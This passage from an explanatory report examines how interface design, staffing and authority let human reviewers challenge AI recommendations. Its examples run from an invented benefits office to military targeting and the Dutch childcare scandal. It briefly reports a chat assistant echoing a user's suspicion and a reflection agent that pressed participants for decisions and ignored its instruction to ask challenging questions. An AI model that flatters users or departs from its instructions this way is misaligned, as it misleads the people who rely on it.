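The benefit also varied with people's "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the advice about a meal was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved at the easier step of spotting the ingredient. In the invented office, claimants don't choose their officer, so a design that works mainly for officers who enjoy mental effort would treat claimants unequally.

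Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use an AI system's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who started a task alone, before a language model helped them, showed stronger critical thinking if they had enough time.

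A fixed wait is the crudest of the three steps, because an officer can let the 30 seconds pass without looking at the case. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) proposes unlocking an assistant once the person has visibly worked on the task, and compares this with unlocking it after the same delay whatever the person does. In the invented office, the score could appear once the officer has opened the claimant's letters and written a reason.

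Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's advice suits those who can form their own view in reasonable time and who have information the system lacks. It also leaves a record of what the advice changed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses the sequence to get such a record. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 scenarios, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. The researchers sorted the results into unchanged plans, additions and harmful edits, and an office could sort its officers' decisions in the same way.

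### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that for many decisions the system should not give a recommendation. Miller compares two friends, Bluster, who always announces the right answer and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you propose and gives you the reasons for and against it. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing is still Bluster's approach, because it only delays the recommendation.

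The survey shows what people like, which the meal experiment suggests is a poor guide. Miller has two better arguments. First, a recommendation takes away the person's control over which options to examine, because the system gives reasons only for its own choice. Second, recommendations fit badly with how experts decide, which is to use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then look for evidence for and against each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

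Evaluative decision support gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering, with no recommendation. It works as follows:

1. The system sets aside the unlikely options and leaves a short list.
2. The person chooses one to examine.
3. The system shows the evidence for and against that option.
4. The person examines others, or compares any two.
5. The person decides.

Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, its scarring, its place on the back and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a public software package that does this for images of skin.

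The system has to calculate what counts as evidence. Le and colleagues use the "weight of evidence" of a fact x for a hypothesis h:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the fact occurs when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive result supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the fact makes no difference.

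Suppose that in the invented office 24% of fraudulent claims and 8% of honest ones come with a late form. The ratio is 3, so lateness has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of fraud. But only 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A late form comes with 48 of the fraudulent claims and 784 of the honest ones, so only about 6% of claims with a late form are fraudulent. A screen that lists "late form" under "evidence for fraud" is accurate, but an officer could take it to mean far more than it does. The office should show the 6% beside it.

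An officer may also count evidence twice if the tool has already flagged the claim. The officer might start from the fact that one flag in four is right, then add the late form as new evidence, even though the lateness may have helped cause the flag.

### What the experiments found

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against each price level, also without a prediction.

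| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence alone | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence on every option cut overreliance by 21 percentage points but raised underreliance by about 7. Participants who saw this evidence took no longer and gave the most accurate likelihoods. When 95 other people explained their choices in writing, those shown evidence on all three prices used the evidence more than the other groups did. They also noticed when two prices had about equal support, a sign that the model was unsure.

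Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such gain. The 375 participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group had buttons that revealed the evidence for and against, as Miller recommends. On average, this group's estimates were the least accurate and those of the group given only a recommendation were the most accurate, but the differences between the groups could be chance. The evidence group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the recommendation group, and only 63% of its members opened both sides of the evidence every time.

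Showing doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis did little for their accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions, according to Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*. It is doubtful that the added confidence helps, particularly for patients, if accuracy doesn't improve too.

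The two larger experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz made people ask for it. Le and colleagues also deliberately chose houses on which the model was wrong half the time, while Kornowicz's model was correct for 15 of 20 people. This difference matters because hiding a recommendation helps most when the recommendation is often wrong.

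Miller recommends the approach for rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. The invented office has high stakes but handles 650 files a month. It could reserve the full procedure for claims where the officer is inclined to stop the payment.

### Questions that test a decision

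A reflection machine questions the person's reasoning without giving an answer. It usually works alongside a decision-support system and asks its questions after the person has reached a provisional decision. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes the support system as thinking "for" the person and the reflection machine as thinking "against" them.

They illustrate the need with a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for over a year. The pain spread to his legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A support tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted until a physiotherapist there wondered about spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, he had surgery, and after three months he had no symptoms.

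Haselager and colleagues want the machine to do what the physiotherapist did, and name three sources for its questions. The invented officer who is about to stop the hospital patient's money might see one of these:

- **The weakest evidence for the decision.** "Your main reason is the late form. Do you know why it was late?"
- **The strongest evidence for the alternative.** "The claimant's last 11 forms arrived on time. What could have changed?"
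- **Missing evidence that could matter.** "Nobody has asked the claimant. Could an answer change your decision?"

The system should question people who agree with its recommendation as well as those who don't. If it questioned only those who disagreed, people could avoid the questions by accepting the recommendation, which would increase the overreliance the questions are meant to prevent.

The back-pain story is a single case. The physiotherapist succeeded by thinking of the right condition, and a machine that asked "Are you sure?" would not have helped much. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) have since built a working prototype for the same kind of patient, described in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*. It copies a support tool already in clinical use and adds five questions, such as whether the patient's age of 47 matters, or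 when and where on the spine an earlier operation took place.

Six spine specialists said the prototype's questions would not particularly help them reflect, since the factors were either part of their normal reasoning or not very important. But they saw some use in reminders at the end of a long day, and thought the questions could teach beginners how the tool works, for example that it counts an earlier operation against surgery, although one from 20 years ago may hardly matter. They wanted questions that fit the case, go beyond standard reasoning, lead to something they can do, come at the right time and don't demand too much. The interviews collected opinions and didn't test whether the questions improved any decision.

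Writing good questions automatically is hard. Fischer and colleagues used a language model to write questions from the weights in LIME explanations, and a few questions asked about facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. But a question can be useful even if the explanation behind it is inaccurate. LIME gave the invented tool's late form 40 points, which misdescribes the rule, but "Why was the form late?" is still the right question to ask.

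Reflection machines have the least evidence behind them of the designs covered so far. They are a reasonable choice when the office can't change the system it already has and the reviewer can learn something new by asking questions.

### Advice only where it is likely to be right

A system abstains when it gives no recommendation on a case because it is too uncertain. It defers when it passes such a case to someone else. If p is the system's chance of being right about a particular case and a is the reviewer's chance without help, a simple rule is to show advice only when

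p > a

A 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, summarised by Kornowicz, used a similar rule. Participants always saw the AI's explanation, but saw its recommendation only on cases where the AI was more likely to be correct. They thought more independently and overrelied on the AI less. A system can also show uncertainty by listing several likely options. Kornowicz cites an image classification study in which such lists improved people's accuracy.

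In the invented office, the officers who read all 650 flagged files judged 340 (52%) correctly, stopping 144 frauds and clearing 196 honest claimants. The tool's implicit advice to stop the payment was right for only 25% of the files. On average, therefore, the tool should select files for review without recommending a decision.

The average could hide a group of claims on which the tool does better. Suppose 150 of the flagged claims have very high scores and 90 of those are fraudulent. The tool is right about 60% of them, which may or may not be more accurate than the officers are on the same claims. The office can find out only if its officers record a judgement on such files before they see the score, so the rule depends on the judge-first step.

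When a tool abstains, an officer who usually sees its advice may assume that it found nothing wrong, and so make an omission error. The screen should therefore give the reason for abstaining, for example "No recommendation: the record does not explain the late form." Abstention also leaves people with the hardest cases, as Bainbridge found automation generally does, so an office that adopts it can't expect its officers to decide cases as quickly as before.

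Officers also need to be able to defer a decision. If they can only stop or continue the payment, an officer who is unsure has to act as if they were sure. A third option could let them send the file to a medical adviser or a question to the claimant. Payments should continue in the meantime, so that the claimant doesn't lose money because the office is uncertain.

### Correcting an input and seeing the score change

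Unlike the designs so far, correctable inputs let the reviewer change what the system uses and see the result. One question in the back-pain prototype comes close to this. The clinician selects a treatment and whether its predicted success should go up or down, and the software finds the smallest change in the patient's data that has the greatest effect. For one patient, changing "expects to recover" from no to yes raised the predicted success of surgery from 23% to 46%.

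The result describes the model, so a clinician should not conclude that cheering the patient up would double the chance of a successful operation. But it shows how much the prediction depends on one questionnaire answer, which the clinician can ask the patient about.

Le and colleagues build the idea into the formula for the weight of evidence. The total for a hypothesis is

woe(h) = Σ γᵢ × woe(h | xᵢ)

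where γᵢ is the importance of fact i to the person. A doctor who sees that the system has counted dense hair in a skin image as evidence can set its γ to zero. The fact then drops out of the total and the others stay.

The invented officer needs three separate controls:

- **Correct a fact.** The office scanned the form late, although it arrived on time. The officer changes the date and attaches the proof, and the record changes for everyone.
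- **Set a fact aside.** The form really was late, but the claimant was in hospital. The date stays as it is, and lateness stops counting in this decision.
- **Try a change.** The officer wants to see what the score would be without the new bank account. Nothing in the record changes.

With these controls, the officer can check the tracking condition on the current claim by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the output changes. If lawmakers extend the deadline for ill people, officers can also apply the new rule from its first day, before the supplier has updated the tool.

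An officer could use the controls to justify any decision by removing facts until the score suits them. The office should require a reason for each fact that an officer corrects or sets aside, and review these reasons. If officers set lateness aside for the same reason every week, the supplier should change the tool.

There is little evidence that such controls improve decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that let them move along a patient's timeline and inspect the data behind a risk prediction. Screen recordings of 12 of them showed that they actively used these features. Their accuracy was 10% higher with the tool than without it, but chance could easily produce that difference. Correctable inputs are justified more by the power they give the officer over the outcome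 than by gains in accuracy.

### Assistants that answer in conversation

Many reviewers now get advice from a language model that they can question. They could use the chat to reason about a case, for example by asking for counterarguments, but few may do so. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a study in which most participants sent only one prompt. The language models in that study improved people's results but made them overconfident about their accuracy.

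A conversation also lets the person influence the advice, for better or worse, as in the title of a paper by Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. If the officer in the example types "this looks like fraud to me, do you agree?", the assistant may just restate the officer's suspicion in better prose. An office that asks its officers to judge a case before consulting the assistant should therefore store that judgement where the assistant can't read it.

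Evidence in a chat usually takes the form of citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that the presence of a source may persuade people whether or not it supports the advice. The size of the harm is uncertain, because wrong recommendations were uncommon in that study and its analysis of whether doctors resisted the advice covers only 48 decisions. The paper's proposal that a citation's apparent support should match its actual support is still sound, so someone has to check whether the cited letter says what the assistant reports.

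An assistant that asks questions can do harm by pressing for answers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an agent meant to help people reflect. Its script required it to get a decision at each step, and it asked again when participants hesitated. The more decisions it demanded, the more doubt participants reported afterwards. Another group answered the same questions in a journal and came to no harm, so the questions themselves did not cause the problem. The paper recommends limiting how many decisions an agent may demand. The agent was also instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it almost never did. A supplier who promises a questioning assistant should therefore provide transcripts as well as the instructions.

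Some kinds of help can lead people to do more of the work themselves. In August 2026, a preregistered experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had people practise fractions with a language model and then take a test without it. Metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to attend to their own thinking, reduced how much work they handed to the assistant. Practising fractions is very different from judging fraud cases, but the same loss of practice is a concern in any office whose officers stop forming their own view.

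### The officer's screen, before and after

The invented office can combine these parts without replacing its model.

| Step | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | A score of 80 and the word "suspicious" | The form's due date and arrival date, earlier forms and letters, with no score |
| First judgement | None | The officer chooses "stop", "continue" or "find out more" and writes a short reason |
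| Support | Coloured bars that explain the flag | Evidence for and against three explanations: hidden income, a good reason for the delay, a mistake by the office |
| Challenge | None | One question about the weakest point, if the officer is inclined to stop the payment |
| Facts | Fixed | The officer can correct a fact or set it aside, and sees the new score |
| Recommendation | Always "stop" | None, unless records show that the tool beats the officers on such claims |
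| Decision | One click to sign, a form to refuse | The same number of steps for each choice, and payment continues while a question is open |

Hiding the score doesn't hide the suspicion unless the office also mixes in some unflagged claims at random.

Suppose the officer reviews the hospital patient's file, chooses "stop" and writes "late form, new account". The screen lists both facts as evidence for hidden income, and 11 punctual forms as evidence against it. Under "a good reason for the delay", it shows that the file contains no explanation and displays the question "Do you know why the form was late?" The officer telephones, the claimant sends a letter from the hospital, and the officer sets the lateness aside. The score falls to 30 and the payment continues. The claimant who was hiding a new job gets the same call but has no explanation, so the officer asks for payslips before deciding.

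The new screen doesn't guarantee that an officer will make the call. They could type "late form" in every box and click through the rest. No trial has tested the whole combination. Of its parts, judging first has the best evidence. Experiments on showing evidence for and against have produced conflicting results, and the questions have barely been tested.

### What the extra thinking costs

A 30-second wait on each of 650 files a month would take nearly five and a half hours, during which the officers might do nothing useful. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case than those who saw only a recommendation. Both delays are short compared with a telephone call to the claimant, which is the step that clears the hospital patient. Officers can make that call only if they have enough time for each case.

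**Fatigue and habituation.** *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* warns that someone who sees the same question 30 times a day learns to answer it without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) finds that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce both performance and trust. The invented office should therefore ask questions only before the decision that does the most harm, which is stopping a payment, and vary them with the case. This makes stopping a payment slightly harder than continuing it, so the office may miss a few more frauds. It can judge whether that is acceptable by how many missed frauds it has already decided to accept to spare an honest claimant.

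**These designs can lower accuracy when the system is good.** In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on meals with wrong advice but by almost nothing overall. One meal in four had wrong advice, so forced participants must have lost about five points on the meals where the advice was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the advice is wrong more than about one time in five. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence without a recommendation reduced overreliance by 21 points and increased underreliance by 7, so it reduces the total number of these mistakes only if the model is wrong more than about one time in four.

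These rough calculations are based on lay people judging meals and houses, but they fit the overall results. The design did well where the model was wrong half the time, while two experiments with a model that was wrong about a quarter of the time found no clear gain. In the invented office, three flags in four are wrong, so the officers should gain a lot from judging for themselves. With software that errs in one case out of 50, the same steps would probably make the results worse. A hospital could still want them, to keep its doctors in practice or able to answer to patients, but it should say so and tell patients how much worse the results are likely to be.

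**Whoever selects the evidence can influence the decision even when the system hides its recommendation.** For one house in Le and colleagues' second experiment, the evidence all pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. Kornowicz found that a system can also narrow people's attention without recommending anything. When participants explained how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three facts on average, while those who could open the evidence mentioned fewer than two.

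The supplier of the hypothetical tool would choose which explanations appear, which facts count as evidence and how unlikely an explanation must be before the tool hides it. If the list contained only "hidden income" and "false address", an officer could weigh the evidence carefully and never consider a hospital stay. Officers should be able to add their own explanations and open the original letter behind every item. A named manager should set the list after checking it against benefits law and the reasons claimants gave in successful appeals.

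## Giving reviewers the time, information and authority to disagree

In the invented office, the officer who telephones the hospital patient needs time for the call, a file that shows what to ask, and the authority to continue the payment if the patient's answer is good. A well-designed screen can supply some of the information, but the office has to provide everything else through its budget and rules.

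### Twelve minutes a file

Suppose one officer has 130 hours a month to review 650 flagged claims, which leaves 12 minutes for each. A proper check takes longer, because the officer reads the earlier forms and letters, telephones the claimant and writes down the result. If each check takes 40 minutes, the office needs 433 hours a month, or 3.3 officers. It can hire more people, flag fewer claims or check less thoroughly.

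**More staff.** Four officers would have 520 hours a month, leaving 87 for busy months, training and appeals. Suppose 12-minute checks clear 40% of the 490 honest claimants, as in the earlier example, and 40-minute checks clear 80%. The three extra officers would then work 390 hours a month so that 196 more people keep their income, or about two hours per person. This option puts officers in the best position to control each decision, but it is the only one that increases the office's wage bill.

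**Flagging fewer claims** would give the officer more time for each. Suppose, as before, that 150 of the flagged claims have very high scores and 90 of those are fraudulent. If only those 150 were flagged, one officer could check them all properly in 100 hours and spend the remaining 30 on 45 claims picked at random, so that being sent for review would not in itself count against a claim. This would leave 110 of the 200 frauds unnoticed instead of 40, but 430 fewer honest people would come under suspicion. The officer would have better control over fewer outcomes, and the manager who sets the threshold would have to answer for the frauds that nobody checks.

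When nobody decides anything, checks become shallower. Reviewers drop the telephone call first because it takes longest, and then they have no way to learn about the hospital stay.

Lack of time also restricts disagreement more than agreement. Suppose signing a stop takes five minutes, while refusing takes 40 because the officer has to find grounds and record them. If an officer has T minutes for n files, and agreeing takes a minutes and disagreeing takes d, the largest number of files on which the officer can disagree is

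(T − n × a) / (d − a)

For the invented office, the limit is (7,800 − 650 × 5) / (40 − 5) = 130. Even an officer who never misjudged a claim would have to sign at least 360 stops against honest people. Training or a better screen can raise the limit only by changing one of the four numbers.

The same formula favours claimants if continuing a payment takes five minutes and stopping one takes 40. The officer could then stop at most 130 payments a month. The shortage of time would lead officers to miss some fraud, which would cost the office money, but it would no longer cause people who had done nothing wrong to lose income. Even an office that can't afford proper checks can choose which kind of mistake its officers make when they run out of time.

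### A thousand targets in a day

Armies have recently tried reviewing very large numbers of recommendations. The best-known example is the American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment in searching drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The system now combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets, and suggests which unit should strike them and with what weapon. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes it as decision support because people make the final decisions, which puts it largely outside the UN's draft rules on autonomous weapons.

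The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

A thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence journal. This is an average pace, and nobody timed a review. Many people worked at once, and they had chosen at least some of the targets before the first day. Better evidence comes from officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. They said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed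 an Iranian school* (2026).

The inquiry concerns an attack on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American intelligence still listed it as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and the ground had play markings by 2018.

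The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, so the rest depends on officials who asked for anonymity. They told the following story:

- An analyst noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The site entered Maven with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.
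- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir says that finding flaws in the intelligence is not its responsibility, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and the one at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site, although this kind of review had become routine.

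It would be wrong to say that the software caused the attack. The false label was years old, and Klare reports that officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. It is unclear whether the missing review would have raised doubts about the site. An article in Lawfare argues that the fault lies in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

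That last reading fits the evidence best. Somebody had the fact that mattered, but it never reached the people deciding, who relied on a check that the supplier says it never agreed to make. An ordinary benefits office could repeat both mistakes with a hospital letter that one department scans and another never sees.

### Twenty seconds, according to six officers

The reporting on Israel's Lavender system is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Common Dreams, their account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the officers say the army did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.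 One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

UPI (2024) recounts a Guardian report that the system had identified 37,000 alleged targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours, although the reports don't claim that officers approved every name. According to Ynetnews, the sources also said that the army approved the system for wide use after sampling its output and finding it 90% accurate. At that accuracy, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Checking whether the target was a man could catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked the wrong man.

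The army denies the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). According to UPI, a spokesman defended Lavender a few days later as software for collecting and analysing information before operations.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since the army could have built a tool that only gathers data and its officers could still have treated the output as a list of targets. The accounts differ on whether anyone did a second analysis after the machine's initial one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The 20-second figure is therefore an allegation by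 unnamed officers, whereas the American government itself reported the pace in Iran.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

The most recent analysis of early Maven use has trouble separating killings the software caused from killings that only happened after it arrived. The journalist Namir Shabibi published the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, in The Intercept in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The method is a simple before-and-after comparison. Maven's algorithms reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and Airwars has long tracked alleged American strikes in the country. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) repeats The Intercept's counts.

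| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

Shabibi's article names other causes. In 2017 the Trump administration lowered the threshold for strikes in Somalia, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and required less certainty that civilians would be safe. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also describes this change. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. Shabibi's article concludes that it is "nigh impossible" to be certain about AI's role.

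In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven may therefore have had no influence on the strikes for part of the "after" period.

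The article's main finding, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is correct. But the same mix of causes means the counts can't rule out a reduction either, since deaths might have risen further without the software. The counts do show that strikes became more frequent and harmed civilians more often while the rules for approving them became looser. That would be a reason for concern even if no operator had used the software.

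During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The commander made the decision, but might not have considered an attack if the software had not detected the vehicle. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he was a farm worker on his way home and that the attack killed two of his friends. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

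### The case for speed

The military's argument for these systems deserves consideration because slow decisions also kill people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach an aircraft's cockpit and now take two or three seconds.

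Another argument for AI is accuracy, because people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 an overloaded American crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in that strike, and one member of its team believes better software would have prevented it. During an early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, and it could equally detect a child.

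The two arguments don't support every use of the software equally. Speed is much safer for cockpit warnings than for targeting, because a false warning leads to a detour and a false target leads to deaths. The public evidence on accuracy is anecdotal. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Newsmax. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether a tool makes things better or worse unless someone checks the results afterwards.

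Speed could also help reviewers. The essay in War on the Rocks accepts that they can't keep their old methods at the new pace, and proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. After Minab, Palantir added a similar function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person quoted in the Los Angeles Times said it had already caught some. Lewis says the function came so late because militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

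An office faces the same choice about the time its tool saves. If software gathers the letters in a file and cuts the proper check from 40 minutes to 25, the invented office needs 271 hours instead of 433. It can use the saved time to call more claimants, or let staff go and keep the 12-minute checks.

### What witnesses told Congress

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure to check whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions.

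The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that recorded only the gun and the gunfire could reasonably have recommended an attack. Ellison also saw the man's panic, had a moment to consider it and had the authority to act on it.

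Other witnesses asked for records. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law doesn't specifically require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether its systems had identified the right targets. He also warned against blaming AI for everything, because people set the rules it works under, including how much civilian harm is acceptable.

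The hearing produced opinions and proposals but no new data on how long reviewers spend or how often they refuse. Its most useful point was that the Pentagon may be unable to answer those questions. An inspector general found in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing the data.

### Risk scores without reasons

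Civilian reviewers usually have more than a few seconds, but they can still lack the information to disagree. The childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands is the best-known example. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised the score.

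An official who knows that a file is high-risk, but not why, can only go through it looking for something wrong. A long file of forms and contracts often contains a fault, such as a missing signature or an undeclared small payment. Under the administration's rules, parents who failed to prove even a minor part of their costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. Thousands of families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

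The model wasn't the only cause of this harm. The all-or-nothing rule came from the administration's reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Investigators also pursued many parents in fraud cases that had begun without the model. But if the model had shown its reasons, an official who saw "not a Dutch national" on the screen could have recognised that it was no evidence of fraud and refused to proceed. They might not have done so. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers could see when a model marked women down, and they followed it as often as they followed a fair one. Officials who are shown the reasons still need the will and the standing to object.

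The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 for suspending drivers without human review. The tax administration did have reviewers, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only their presence.

### Who may say no, and at what price

The EU's AI Act requires reviewers to have the authority to override a system, and the British regulator expects the same. Neither settles whether overriding the system should be harder than agreeing with it.

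There is a reasonable argument for asking reviewers to justify each departure from a system's advice, because people sometimes depart from it for bad reasons. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment followed their own preferences for women or for Germans, and American judges have overruled advice to release defendants. If a system is more accurate than its reviewers, asking for a justification protects the people affected from prejudice and whim.

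In the invented office, this argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Three flags in four are wrong, so an officer who refused every stop without reading the case would be right more often than one who approved them all. It makes more sense to tie the duty to give reasons to the harm a decision could cause. An officer who stops a payment should name evidence other than the score, because "the system flagged it" only repeats the accusation. An officer who continues a payment should also write a line explaining why, so that the office can notice if someone always favours the same kind of claimant.

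Who may override the system matters as much as how they do it. If an officer needs a manager's approval to keep a payment running, the manager holds the authority and the officer only advises. If the manager approves requests in batches on Friday afternoons, nobody exercises that authority. In the invented office, any officer should be able to keep a payment running without approval. Stopping a payment should require a second signature, which adds protection only if the second person looks at the evidence before seeing the first person's conclusion.

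Officers also notice problems that a single refusal can't fix. Someone who handles flagged claims all month may realise that late forms and new bank accounts often come from people leaving hospital. The analyst who saw the changes at Minab similarly made an accurate observation but had no effective way to report it. Officers therefore need a way to question the tool as well as individual cases. A named manager should have to reply within a set time and be able to exclude a factor or switch off the tool during an investigation.

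Blame can stop reviewers from using any of these powers. Suppose an officer has nothing to go on except a flag, which is right one time in four. Let M be the blame the officer gets for letting a fraud through, and W the blame for stopping an honest person's money. The officer's average blame is 0.25 × M for refusing to sign and 0.75 × W for signing, so signing is safer for the officer whenever M is more than three times W.

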